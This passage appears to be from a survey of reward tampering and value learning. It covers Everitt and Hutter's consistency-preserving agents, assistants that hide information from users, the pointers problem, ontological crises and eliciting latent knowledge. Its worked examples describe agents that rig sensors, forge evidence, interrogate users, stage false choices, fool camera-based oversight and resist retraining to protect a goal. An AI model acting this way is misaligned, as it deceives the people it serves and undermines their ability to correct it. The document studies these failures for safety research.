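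If the designers score the robot on the belief it will hold afterwards, covering the sensor and forgetting is worth 0.69, compared with 0.2 for doing nothing. If the robot instead uses its present expectation of R\*, both options are worth 0.2, because it foresees that its later, higher estimate will be wrong.

Cleaning would give the first kind of robot an average belief of 0.8, so it would still prefer cleaning to a single false reading. But each reading of 1 multiplies the odds by nine. If the robot forgets its tampering and treats repeated readings as independent, two false readings raise its belief to 0.95 and three raise it to 0.99, so it would prefer deceiving itself to cleaning.

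The second kind of robot has a reason to remember its tampering if it must act later. Suppose it can clean after seeing the reading, and cleaning subtracts 0.3 from its total, so cleaning is worth 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. If it reads the uncovered sensor, it leaves the room alone after a 1 and cleans after a 0, and its expected total is 0.26 × 0.69 + 0.74 × 0.5 = 0.55. If it covers the sensor and remembers, it cleans anyway and gets 0.5. If it covers the sensor and forgets, it wrongly thinks the room is probably clean, leaves it alone, and gets 0.2. An agent with limited memory could still forget its own tampering by accident, but it would have no reason to make itself forget.

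Similar reasoning applies to evidence about what people want. The forum post *Value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death* imagines an AI that is unsure whether to value cake or death and can ask a human. If the AI learns that it should value cake as soon as it knows the human would answer "cake", it has nothing to gain by manipulating the answer.

### Value reinforcement learning

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, tried to build this protection into an agent without telling it which actions count as tampering. In their model, the agent acts once and receives one reward. The principal has a true utility function u\*, unknown to the agent, which gives a value to every state. She sees the resulting state s and issues an *inner reward*, u\*(s). The agent receives only the *observed reward*,

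r = d_s(u\*(s)),

where d_s describes any distortion of the signal in state s, like the corruption function in Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues' model.

The agent has two sets of beliefs. The distribution B predicts what will happen, including the effects of distortion. B(s | a) is the probability of reaching state s after action a, and B(r | s) is the probability of then observing reward r. The distribution C describes what the principal might value and does not account for distortion. It gives each candidate utility function u a prior probability C(u), and C(r | s) is the total probability of the candidates that give state s the value r.

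The simplest version of the agent learns from r as if it were the inner reward, and then scores the state with what it has learned:

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) · u(s),

summing over s, r and u. Everitt and Hutter prove that this agent chooses exactly like a standard reinforcement learner. Once it has observed r in state s, it rules out every utility function that gives s any other value. All the remaining candidates value s at r, so their average is r too. Like the forgetful robot, the agent interprets a rigged signal as though it were honest.

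In their chess example, the agent can either lose or reach a neutral position, and it considers two utility functions:

| Utility function | Prior probability | Neutral position | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ (the true one) | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| u₂ | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The agent's best plan is to lose on purpose and rig its sensor to show 1. Only u₂ fits that evidence, and u₂ gives a loss the value 1. This plan steers the agent's learning towards the goal that is easier to satisfy.

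To prevent this, Everitt and Hutter restrict the agent to *consistency-preserving* actions, for which B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward r and every state s the action could lead to. This means the agent must be as likely to observe a reward, by its own estimate, as it thinks the principal might be to give that reward sincerely. After a loss, a reward of 1 has probability 1/3 under C but probability 1 under B if the sensor is rigged, so the agent may not rig the sensor and lose. It may lose without rigging the sensor, but this is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so it prefers the neutral position.

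Their main theorem shows why this works in general. For a consistency-preserving action, we can replace B(r | s) with C(r | s) and apply Bayes' rule:

Σ_r B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) = Σ_r C(r | s) · C(u) · C(r | s, u) / C(r | s) = C(u).

The agent's expected belief about u after the reward therefore equals its belief before. Putting this into the formula for V gives

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s),

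summing over s and u. The observed reward has dropped out, so the agent has no reason to choose one permitted action over another for the sake of the signal.

The agent can still learn. In Everitt and Hutter's analogy, deciding to look in a fridge should not change your belief about whether there is milk inside, but seeing milk should. They want to exclude actions that resemble opening the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

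They say the requirement that expected beliefs about values stay the same is a version of *conservation of expected ethics*, a principle from Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015). Armstrong was concerned that an agent which follows its current values while learning new ones has a motive to manipulate the learning.

If the designers simply gave the agent the final formula and C stayed fixed, the agent would never learn what the principal wants. If C changed after each reward, the agent would have a different objective at each step and would have a reason to prevent the next change. Everitt and Hutter instead score the agent using its later beliefs. This is the dangerous design in the forgetful robot example, so they use the restriction to stop the agent from manipulating those beliefs.

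They tested the agent on a toy problem with 20 states. Each state combined one of five situations with one of four treatments of the signal: no distortion, a reversed sign, a constant −3 or a constant 3. The ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state with the constant 3, the highest possible reward. The restricted agent chose only consistency-preserving actions, and under most settings all of these left the signal undistorted. But the programmers had built the effects of each distortion into B, and the agent could go straight to any state. The experiment confirms that the mathematics works as intended, but doesn't show that an agent could learn suitable beliefs from experience.

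### What the restriction assumes and allows

One advantage is that the designers don't have to list the ways an agent could tamper. But they do have to provide a C that agrees with B whenever the signal is undistorted, which is difficult. Everitt and Hutter suggest finding a few states where the designers are sure the signal is undistorted, and inferring C from the rewards B predicts there. In the experiment, which had seven possible rewards and ten candidate utility functions, two well-chosen states were enough to recover C. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to do this for a large or infinite set of candidates, and how much protection an approximate match would give.

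They also assume that at least one consistency-preserving action exists, and that the signal is accurate unless the agent deliberately distorts it. The cleaning robot's sensor violates the second assumption because it is wrong 10% of the time even without tampering. Everitt and Hutter expect the method to extend to noisier kinds of evidence, such as a person's actions or advice, but do not prove it.

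The restriction compares probabilities of rewards, so it can permit tampering that leaves those probabilities unchanged. Suppose the robot has a perfect sensor, knows that its owner wants a clean room, and has already cleaned it. The sensor would read 1 whether or not it was covered, so covering it is consistency-preserving. This does no harm if the robot acts only once, but if the room gets dirty again tomorrow, the covered sensor will be useless. Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that their agent could distort its signal by accident, although they think this unlikely because distortion usually takes deliberate effort. They leave the extension to many time steps for future work.

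There is another gap if one of the candidate utility functions assigns value to the signal itself. Such a function is consistent with every observed reward, distorted or not, so no reward can be evidence against it (as in Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument about messages and what they refer to). The main theorem removes the incentive to shift beliefs between utility functions, but an agent that already gives this candidate enough weight would still have an incentive to rig the signal. Everitt and Hutter therefore look for candidates whose value changes by at most ε when the signal is distorted, so that the agent has little to gain from distorting it.

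Conserving expected beliefs also doesn't protect people from the agent's methods. *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough* (Armstrong, 2016) considers an AI that learns its values from people's answers. The AI could ask nobody, ask casually or ask emphatically. It could also build a robot that randomly rewires people to give one answer or the other, or one that predicts each person's answer and rewires them to give the opposite. If the AI initially considers two sets of values equally likely, all five options leave its expected belief unchanged. As with Armstrong and colleagues' unriggable processes, the agent can't shift the expected result, but it can still change the actual one.

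A follow-up post, *Learning desiderata*, separates three properties a learning agent should have: it should want to learn, not try to influence the direction of its learning, and not damage the world in the process. Conservation of expected ethics is the second property, and an agent can have it without the third.

### Better evidence as an instrumental goal

Direct learning, in which the agent maximises the reward given by the intended parameter θ\* and treats the principal's data as evidence about it, takes a different approach. The agent may do anything to the data, but the design should leave it no reason to falsify them. Everitt and colleagues state the result as their Claim 4: the only instrumental goal such an agent may have for the principal's data is to make them more informative about θ\*. They rely on three assumptions:

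- The data are private to the agent, so they don't directly affect the state of the world.
- The data carry no information about how the world changes. In the diagram, no arrow leads from θ\* to the states.
- The reward doesn't depend on the data.

Under the first and third assumptions, the data can affect the reward only through the agent's later actions, so the agent's only reason to influence the data is to get better information. Under the second assumption, the data are informative only about θ\*.

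The first assumption fails if other people read the same data. Suppose the owner's written instructions also go to a cleaning firm that always succeeds, and the robot believes there is a 0.9 probability that she wants the room clean. If the robot cleans the room itself, its expected reward is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If it forges an instruction to clean and leaves the work to the firm, its expected reward is 0.9. The forgery fools the firm but doesn't change the robot's belief about what she wants. So an agent with a latent reward can have a reason to falsify its evidence when somebody else acts on that evidence.

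If the third assumption fails, the agent may seek particular data for their own sake. For example, if R\* rewarded the robot whenever the owner said "well done", the robot could gain by getting her to say it when the room was still dirty.

Even when all three assumptions hold, wanting better information can cause harm. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user about her preferences. We can put numbers on this for the robot. Suppose its owner wants the room clean with probability 0.6 and left alone with probability 0.4. If the robot asks casually, she gives the right answer 90% of the time. If it wakes her at night and keeps questioning her, she thinks harder and is right 99% of the time. With accuracy q, following her answer is worth 0.8q + 0.08:

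| What the robot does | Accuracy of her answer | Expected latent reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cleans without asking | — | 0.56 |
| Asks casually | 0.9 | 0.80 |
| Interrogates her | 0.99 | 0.87 |

The robot gains 0.07 by interrogating her, so it will do so unless R\* includes a penalty of more than 0.07 for her distress. An R\* that scores only the condition of the room has no such penalty. The evidence is uncorrupted, and the room is more likely to end up as she wants it, but the robot has treated her badly. Claim 4 rules out a motive for corrupting evidence but doesn't limit how the agent may collect it.

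### When the likelihood is wrong

"More informative" here means more informative according to the agent's own likelihood, which the designer had to supply. Suppose the interrogated owner says "clean" every time to make the robot go away, instead of thinking harder. The robot still believes these answers are 99% accurate, so it expects a reward of 0.87. But the answer is always the same, so it carries no information. The robot always cleans, and its real expected reward is 0.56, less than the 0.80 it would have got by asking politely.

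The agent also cannot discover the mistake from the results. It sees a clean room and remembers the owner saying she wanted one, but it never observes whether she was telling the truth.

A likelihood for human behaviour must also specify what the person would have done in other circumstances. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that when a human and a robot pursue the human's goal together, how the robot updates its beliefs depends on the human's entire policy, not only on the action it observed. The word "clean" is conclusive evidence that the owner wants a clean room if she says it only when she wants one, but it is no evidence if she says it whatever she wants.

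An agent can also make the opposite error and ignore a correction that it wrongly considers uninformative. Everitt and colleagues see ignoring a correction as harmless if the correction was mistaken, but a misspecified likelihood could make an agent dismiss a sound one. They suggest combining direct learning with the design that ignores future changes to its objective. Such an agent would have no reason to stop people from changing the learning process, so people who noticed a faulty likelihood could replace it.

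### Hiding information from the principal

Claim 4 concerns information that reaches the agent. The agent may also control what the principal sees, and so influence her later actions. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, ask whether an AI assistant would ever hide information from a person whose goal it fully shares.

Their model extends cooperative inverse reinforcement learning to a world that neither the human nor the assistant fully sees. An assistant's action *interferes with observations* if another action would have the same effect on the world and the immediate reward but give the human a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if we could produce the second from the first by discarding detail or adding noise, but couldn't produce the first from the second that way.

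In the simplest case, an assistant that shares the human's goal does best by revealing its own failures. Suppose it installs software on a remote machine, and the installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, running the experiment has an expected value of −0.5, so she doesn't run it and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on, she runs the experiment only when the installation worked, which raises the expected value to 0.5. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant which knows nothing the human can't observe never needs to interfere with what she observes, provided that she also plays optimally.

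An assistant with private knowledge may need to change what the human sees. In the paper's next example, a programmer lists the available versions of CUDA, software for computing on graphics processors. The assistant knows which versions are compatible with her other software, but she doesn't. It can't send her a message, but it can remove versions from the list. Its best option is to remove the incompatible ones, so that whatever she picks will work. If four versions were available, only one was compatible and she picked at random, her chance of picking the right one would rise from 1/4 to 1. This works even if she doesn't know the list has been altered.

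This looks odd because free information never makes a single decision-maker worse off. Emmons and colleagues resolve the puzzle by looking at the assistant's whole policy. A shortened list contains less information if the programmer has no idea why versions are missing, but if she knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible ones, she can learn from it which versions are compatible, which the full list didn't show. They prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids interference in this broader sense.

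Such a pair may require behaviour that no real person would adopt. Suppose the assistant will later have to choose a computer for the user, and needs to know whether she prefers machines built for graphics processing or for general computing. Only two general-purpose machines are available now. She could signal a preference for graphics by picking machine 1, but only if she and the assistant had agreed on this code. If she just picks the machine she likes better, as a real person would, the assistant's best response is to deceive her by making one of them look like a graphics machine, so that her choice reveals her preference.

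The last incentive comes from human error. A user must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The full manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better. Emmons and colleagues assume that the user is Boltzmann-rational, so she makes more mistakes when the options seem closer in value. With their parameter β set to 1, she does as follows:

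| What she reads | Values she compares | Chance of choosing correctly | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 4 and 0 | 0.982 | 3.93 |
| Full manual, small difference | 1 and 0 | 0.731 | 0.73 |
| Full manual, large difference | 7 and 0 | 0.999 | 6.99 |

The average over the two cases with the full manual is 3.86, so the assistant gives her the summary. The advantage is small and depends on this model of her mistakes. A user who reads "1 and 0" and reliably picks the 1 would do just as well with the manual.

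In a simulation, a human chose among five products, each worth the sum of two random attributes. She saw one attribute of each product, and the assistant saw the other attribute of some of them and could hide products from her. When she chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding all but one product, which amounted to choosing for her. When she chose more carefully, hiding too many products wasted what she knew about the attributes she could see. An assistant with no private information did worse with each product it hid, while one with more private information had reason to hide more. The simulated human drew no conclusions from the fact that products were missing, although a real person might.

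All this interference is benign in the sense that it raises the human's own expected reward. Emmons and colleagues say "interference" instead of "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities, though she will be less certain. Few users know their assistant's policy that well. The filtered list and the summary still seem easy to defend, because neither shows the user anything false. The imaginary graphics machine is harder to defend, because the user believes in an option that doesn't exist, and the benefit comes later, when the assistant chooses for her.

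An assistant also has less reason to hide information when it and the user can communicate. If the assistant can tell the user everything it knows, it has no need to filter lists, and if the user can also tell it what she wants, it has no need to stage false choices. Emmons and colleagues prove both results for communication that is free and unlimited. They expect interference to remain relevant in practice because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them. Better communication also doesn't remove the incentive to interfere that comes from the user's mistakes. Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants disclose when they interfere and let users override it.

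An outsider who sees only that an assistant hides information can't tell whether it does so for the user's benefit. The proofs assume that the assistant has the right reward function, or at least the right prior over reward functions. If it has the wrong one, it can filter a list just as selectively to steer the user towards what it wrongly believes they want.

A later thesis from the University of California, Berkeley, *The Alignment Problem Under Partial Observability*, extends this work. It finds that partial observability makes it harder to design assistants that let people switch them off. It also finds that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training AI assistants on people's judgements of their behaviour, can lead to deception when people see only part of what happened. In the logging example, an assistant that aims for a good rating may gain by keeping the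 log switched off, because the person rating it will never see the error message.

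## Whether the latent variable stays the one that was meant

The designer of an agent with a latent reward defines R\* on a variable in a model, such as one representing the condition of a room. Something has to connect that variable to the actual room. If the connection is wrong, or goes wrong later, the agent will pursue something nobody intended.

The reward numbers can't supply the connection. Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of 7 means nothing until we interpret it. If we multiply all of an agent's utilities by ten and add three, it makes the same choices. They therefore treat the numbers as a notation for preferences about how to behave. This helps us compare goals, but it doesn't tell us what the preferences are about. The robot that cared about its owner's satisfaction and the one that cared about her room made the same choices until one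 of them had access to the drug.

### The pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth starts from the principal's side. His stand-in for a person is an ideal Bayesian agent with a causal graph over variables X, which picks the action a that maximises

E[u(X) | do(A = a)].

Most of these variables are latent. The person's eyes and ears detect only light and sound, but her model contains trees, cars and other people. The model is too large to compute in full, so she computes only the parts she needs for a decision. She can therefore value the happiness of someone she will never meet or think about.

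She wants the variables themselves to have good values, not just to believe that they do. But the variables are defined only within her model. If she values the happiness of ghosts and there are no ghosts, no state of the world counts as giving her what she wants. The *pointers problem* is to find out what, if anything, her variables correspond to in the world or in another agent's model, and to define "correspond" precisely enough to build it into an AI's objective.

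Wentworth goes through several ways an AI might try to learn what such a person values. One is to show her pictures of possible worlds and ask her to rank them. If one of these worlds contains a genocide that the pictures don't show, she won't mark that world down for it. If some pictures show mass graves in news reports and she ranks those worlds low, the AI may learn what affects her estimate of u rather than u itself, and conclude that she wants genocides kept out of the news.

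The AI could instead describe its possible actions and have her rank those. Her ranking is then only as good as her own predictions, and she may lack the time or knowledge to foresee what a complicated plan would do. Her model may not even have the variables needed to represent the plan, just as a person in the Middle Ages had none for genetic engineering.

Inferring her values from her behaviour doesn't work either, even though she is perfectly rational. Suppose u is the sum of v, which depends on her room, and w, which depends on the happiness of a stranger she can't affect. The expected value of w is then the same whatever she does, so w doesn't affect her choices. Her behaviour therefore fits any w equally well, including one that rewards the stranger's misery, which matters if the AI can affect the stranger.

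All of these stem from a dilemma about which model the AI should use. If it adopts the person's model, it inherits her mistakes and will predict badly, but a better model may not contain the variables that her values depend on.

The problem is often less serious than the ghost example suggests because, as Wentworth says, some latent variables do seem to match real patterns. You can learn about other trees by examining one, so even an alien with a very different model would have a reason to recognise trees as a category. For the same reason, a cleaning robot can probably find something in its model that matches "dirt on the floor". It is less clear that the robot would find a single match for "a pleasant home", and its owner might not notice that it had chosen the wrong one until it acted.

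### When the predictive model changes

Even a correct match can become incorrect when the agent updates its model. Everitt and colleagues show this for belief-based rewards, the general form of Hibbard's proposal, in which the reward function takes the agent's belief as input. An agent has to store its belief in some form, such as a list of numbers, and the same list can represent different beliefs in different models.

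Suppose the cleaning robot's model lists the probability of a clean room first and the probability of a dirty room second. If the robot is 90% sure the room is clean, its belief is (0.9, 0.1), and the reward function returns the first number. Later the robot retrains its model, and the new one happens to list the states in the opposite order, so the same belief becomes (0.1, 0.9). The reward function still returns the first number, which is now the probability that the room is dirty. The robot now prefers a dirty room, because a room that is 90% likely to be clean scores 0.1 and one that is certainly dirty scores 1.

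The robot's response to retraining depends on whether it plans for it, as with changes to the reward function. If it does, it foresees that tomorrow's robot will leave the room dirty, which is worth 0 by today's standard, while cleaning with the old model would be worth 0.8. It would therefore give up as much as 0.8 for each remaining day to stop the retraining. This is Everitt and colleagues' Claim 8, that such an agent may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model. They assume a fixed reward function and a private model, meaning one that affects the world only through the agent's actions. If the reward function could change too, the robot could also protect its aim by updating the function to match the new model.

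Claim 9 covers an agent that chooses each action as though it would keep its present model and objective. Under the same assumptions, it has no instrumental goal to influence the model. It won't resist retraining, but it also won't try to prevent the reversal, and afterwards it will want a dirty room. The choice is between an agent that may refuse to learn and one that relies on its designers to keep its reward function consistent with its model.

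Removing the incentive to change the model, as in Claim 9, also helps against input tampering, because an agent that knows it has faked its observations gains nothing from them. Everitt and colleagues add two conditions. The reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent may find belief states that are wrongly scored as success. The beliefs must also contain the relevant facts. Training a model only to predict observations does not reward it for tracking facts that no future observation could reveal. In their grid with fake diamonds, tracking the real diamonds helps prediction because the agent can clear its view later. Tracking them would not help if the agent were permanently blinded.

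### Translating a goal into a new model

The reordered list is a mild case, because both models contain the same two states. In other cases, a new model may have nothing that matches the old variable. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives the example of an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the motion of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the model may not include them. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*, where an ontology is the set of things that exist according to a model.

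An agent that maximises its observed reward never has this problem, because a reading of 1 is still 1 under any theory of physics. De Blanc considers this way out and rejects it for the familiar reason that the agent may manipulate the signal. His own method is to translate the goal. For each state s in the new model, a map φ gives a probability for each state t in the old one. The new utility is then the average of the old utilities:

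U′(s) = Σ_t φ(t | s) · U(t).

To find φ, he looks for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let either model stand in for the other. If we translate a state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there and translate the result back, we should get roughly what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also predict similar observations after translation. He measures each mismatch with a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, adds them up and searches for the maps with the lowest total.

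De Blanc tested this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. The table shows the map he found, with his goal and, for comparison, a second goal of standing in the third of the four positions (this column is this reference's own calculation):

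| New position | Matching old position | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the third position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The map translates the first goal as one would hope, but its translation of the second is harder to judge. In the old corridor, the third position was both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. In the new one, these are different places, and the map favours the one next to the right end. That may or may not be what the programmer meant, and the old utility function doesn't settle the question, because the programmer had no reason to distinguish the two.

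The method would repair the robot's reordered list. The sensor usually reads 1 in one of the new states and 0 in the other, so the map would match them to "clean" and "dirty" whatever their order. But the method could not tell apart two states that behave identically in every observable way, because it uses only the structure of the models.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it isn't computationally feasible for large models. The method also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and actions. Even in the corridor, the search found several local optima, and he reports the best of ten runs. He describes the two maps as nearly undoing each other, but this overstates how well they do so for the middle position. If we translate that position into the old model and back, we return to it only 28% of the time.

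The experiment-based rewards in Vanessa Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* need no translation, because any model that predicts observations also determines the value of these rewards. If the cleaning robot's reward is the average corrected reading after the robot has removed any cover from the sensor, the order of the model's states doesn't affect the reward.

This works only if the designer can state the goal as an experiment. Designers usually start with a reward defined in just one model, and Kosoy leaves open how to turn that into an experiment-based reward. She does not know whether de Blanc's translation would always respect her rule that mixing states averages their rewards. One of her suggestions is to choose the simplest experiment-based reward that agrees with the original wherever the original applies. As with the corridor, the simplest extension could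 still differ from the one the designer had in mind.

### The easy and hard problems of wireheading

A designer could also skip translation by keeping the examples the agent learned its goal from. Abram Demski discusses this in *Stable Pointers to Value II* and compares it with two wireheading problems.

The *easy problem* arises for an agent that predicts its reward system's output and tries to make that output high, because such an agent gains by hacking the system. The solution is what Demski calls an *observation-utility agent*, which judges future plans by its current utility function.

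The *hard problem* arises when the utility function is meant to capture what a human wants. The designer has to define how much the human likes a plan, and the agent can often manipulate whatever the definition refers to. One response is to have the agent choose individual actions a human would approve of, instead of planning for high approval in the long run. But the agent then needs a trustworthy model of human approval, and it may be less capable than agents that plan ahead.

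In a forum comment, Everitt matched the easy problem to reward function tampering and the hard problem to feedback tampering, in which the agent influences the feedback that trains its reward function. The 2021 paper uses "reward function tampering" for both, so the match holds only if the term is limited to changing the function itself. His agent that judges the future by its present reward function corresponds to Demski's observation-utility agent. He could not fit input tampering into Demski's distinction.

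Demski compares the problem to teaching an AI to build bridges. If the AI learns to recognise bridges from camera images, it can meet its goal by playing a video of a bridge in front of the camera. The designers can add examples of this trick, labelled as failures, but they can't foresee every trick. It would be better for the AI to learn a model of the world only by predicting well, and then learn separately which states of that model count as a successful bridge. It would then reject a new trick because no bridge gets built. If its model later changes, it can relearn the goal from the same labelled examples. This would also fix the robot's reordered list, since the relearned reward function would pick out the second number.

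Because people labelled the training examples, the hypothesis "a situation that people labelled as a bridge in this training set" always fits them at least as well as "a bridge" does. Adding negative examples can't rule out the first hypothesis, because it fits whatever labels people give them.

We can estimate how strongly labelling mistakes would favour the wrong hypothesis. Suppose the owner labels 1,000 rooms and gets 3% of them wrong at random. Under the hypothesis "the room is clean", 30 of the labels are errors. At a known error rate of 3%, accounting for them takes about 0.194 bits per label, or 194 bits in all. Under the wrong hypothesis, "she labelled the room clean", there are no errors to account for, provided the robot's model includes the labelling. If a hypothesis's prior probability halves with each extra bit of description, the wrong hypothesis ends up more probable unless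 its description is at least 194 bits longer. If she makes no mistakes, the labels favour neither hypothesis, and the result depends only on the prior.

Demski suggests asking people about invented examples, including bridges in imaginary worlds where nobody is labelling anything. The two hypotheses differ on those bridges. But people would have to understand what the AI was imagining, so the AI would have to explain its learned model in human terms.

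### Eliciting latent knowledge

Getting such explanations is itself a research problem. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describe an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A learned predictor forecasts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. Another model, trained on human judgements, scores the forecasts, and the AI carries out the sequence whose forecast scores best. Some of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond while leaving a picture of it in front of the camera.

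A predictor that forecasts that picture correctly must in some sense have inferred that someone will tamper with the camera. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, means training a system to report such facts. More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even if the AI can find ways to make all of them misleading.

The obvious approach is to add a *reporter* that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?". People can train it on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters this could produce. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's internal variables into the ones people use. For example, if the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's coordinates and checks whether they lie inside the vault. A *human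 simulator* answers with what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions.

| Case | Camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Obvious theft | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| Theft with undetectable camera tampering | Diamond | No | Yes |

Training can use only cases like the first two, in which the reporters agree, so both fit the training data equally well. But if people make predictable mistakes in their labels, the human simulator fits better. If training produces the human simulator, the vault AI again gets its best scores from plans that fool people.

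ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, which is much the same as Wentworth's problem. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a later call for solutions, singles out the case in which the two models divide up the world in very different ways. One proposed solution was to favour reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator ignores most of that state. ARC's *ELK prize results* give a counterexample in which the reporter uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the video. Its answers vary a lot with that state but don't report what the predictor has inferred.

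*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalises this worry as a theorem, using causal influence diagrams. In its main example, developers train an AI to answer questions about weather reports that list temperature, rainfall and wind. Sunshine affects these measurements, but the developers don't observe it, so their feedback can't depend on it directly, and the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the training objective.

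Suppose the developers judge whether the sun is shining from temperature alone, and this always gives the right answer during a summer of training. An honest agent and an agent that predicts the developers' verdict would give the same answers all summer. On a bright, cold winter day, the honest agent says the sun is shining if it has worked that out, while the other agent says it isn't. The developers would give the second agent better marks.

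Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy that relies on feedback and considers only the agent's behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if the feedback is perfect throughout training. The theorem doesn't show that training will produce a dishonest agent, or even that it is likely to. It also doesn't rule out methods that examine how an agent works inside, or that have some other basis for preferring one capable agent over another. The paper shows that in some circumstances correct feedback gives an agent an incentive to answer honestly.

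Experiments have mostly tested an easier version of the problem. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of language models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One model, for instance, wrote replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The researchers then gave another language model various tools for finding the secret. Many of these improved on simple baselines, and the best results came from writing the first words of the model's reply and letting it continue. This shows that researchers can recover information that a model leaves out of its direct answers. But the researchers could check every answer because they had planted the secrets, and each secret was something people have a word for. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about variables that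 a model uses but people have no word for.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) argues that the gap between what models represent and what they report is an empirical fact as well as a theoretical concern. It cites work that, without using truth labels, found patterns in language models' internal activity that track whether a statement is true. It proposes training a model under several levels of oversight, telling it which level applies, and then asking it at deployment to answer as if for an ideal evaluator, in the hope that it will extend the trend from weak to strong oversight. But if the model is trained only on judgements of its answers, Friedl and colleagues' theorem seems to apply. A model could satisfy every evaluator it met in training and still give the wrong answers for an ideal one it never met. Experiments would be needed to find out whether real models tend to do this.

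### The wrong variable without any tampering

An agent with the wrong latent variable can fail its principal without interfering with anything. Suppose the designer meant R\* to be the cleanliness of the room, but the variable in the robot's model is whether any dirt is visible on the floor. The sensor responds to the real condition of the room, including dirt under the rug. The robot can clean, cover the sensor, or sweep everything under the rug, which always gets the dirt out of sight.

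| Action | Expected sensor reading | Intended latent reward | Latent reward the robot has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the room | 0.74 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Cover the sensor | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sweep dirt under the rug | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

The robot sweeps the dirt under the rug without touching the sensor, falsifying its beliefs or trying to change its owner's mind. The earlier test for tampering would find nothing, since the sensor still responds to the room as it did before. Everitt and colleagues say that their designs leave this problem open, because removing the incentive to tamper doesn't give the agent a good reward function.

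In this case the latent reward makes things worse. If covering the sensor were impossible, a robot that maximised the reading would clean the room, because cleaning gives 0.74 and hiding the dirt gives 0.1. The robot with the latent reward sees the low reading and ignores it, because its model correctly represents the floor as looking clear.

The owner can see the low reading too, and she can tell from it that something is wrong, which she couldn't do if the sensor were covered. But if she responds by changing the robot's goal, a robot that plans for such changes has a reason to keep her from finding out. It may then cover the sensor after all, to protect the wrong goal.
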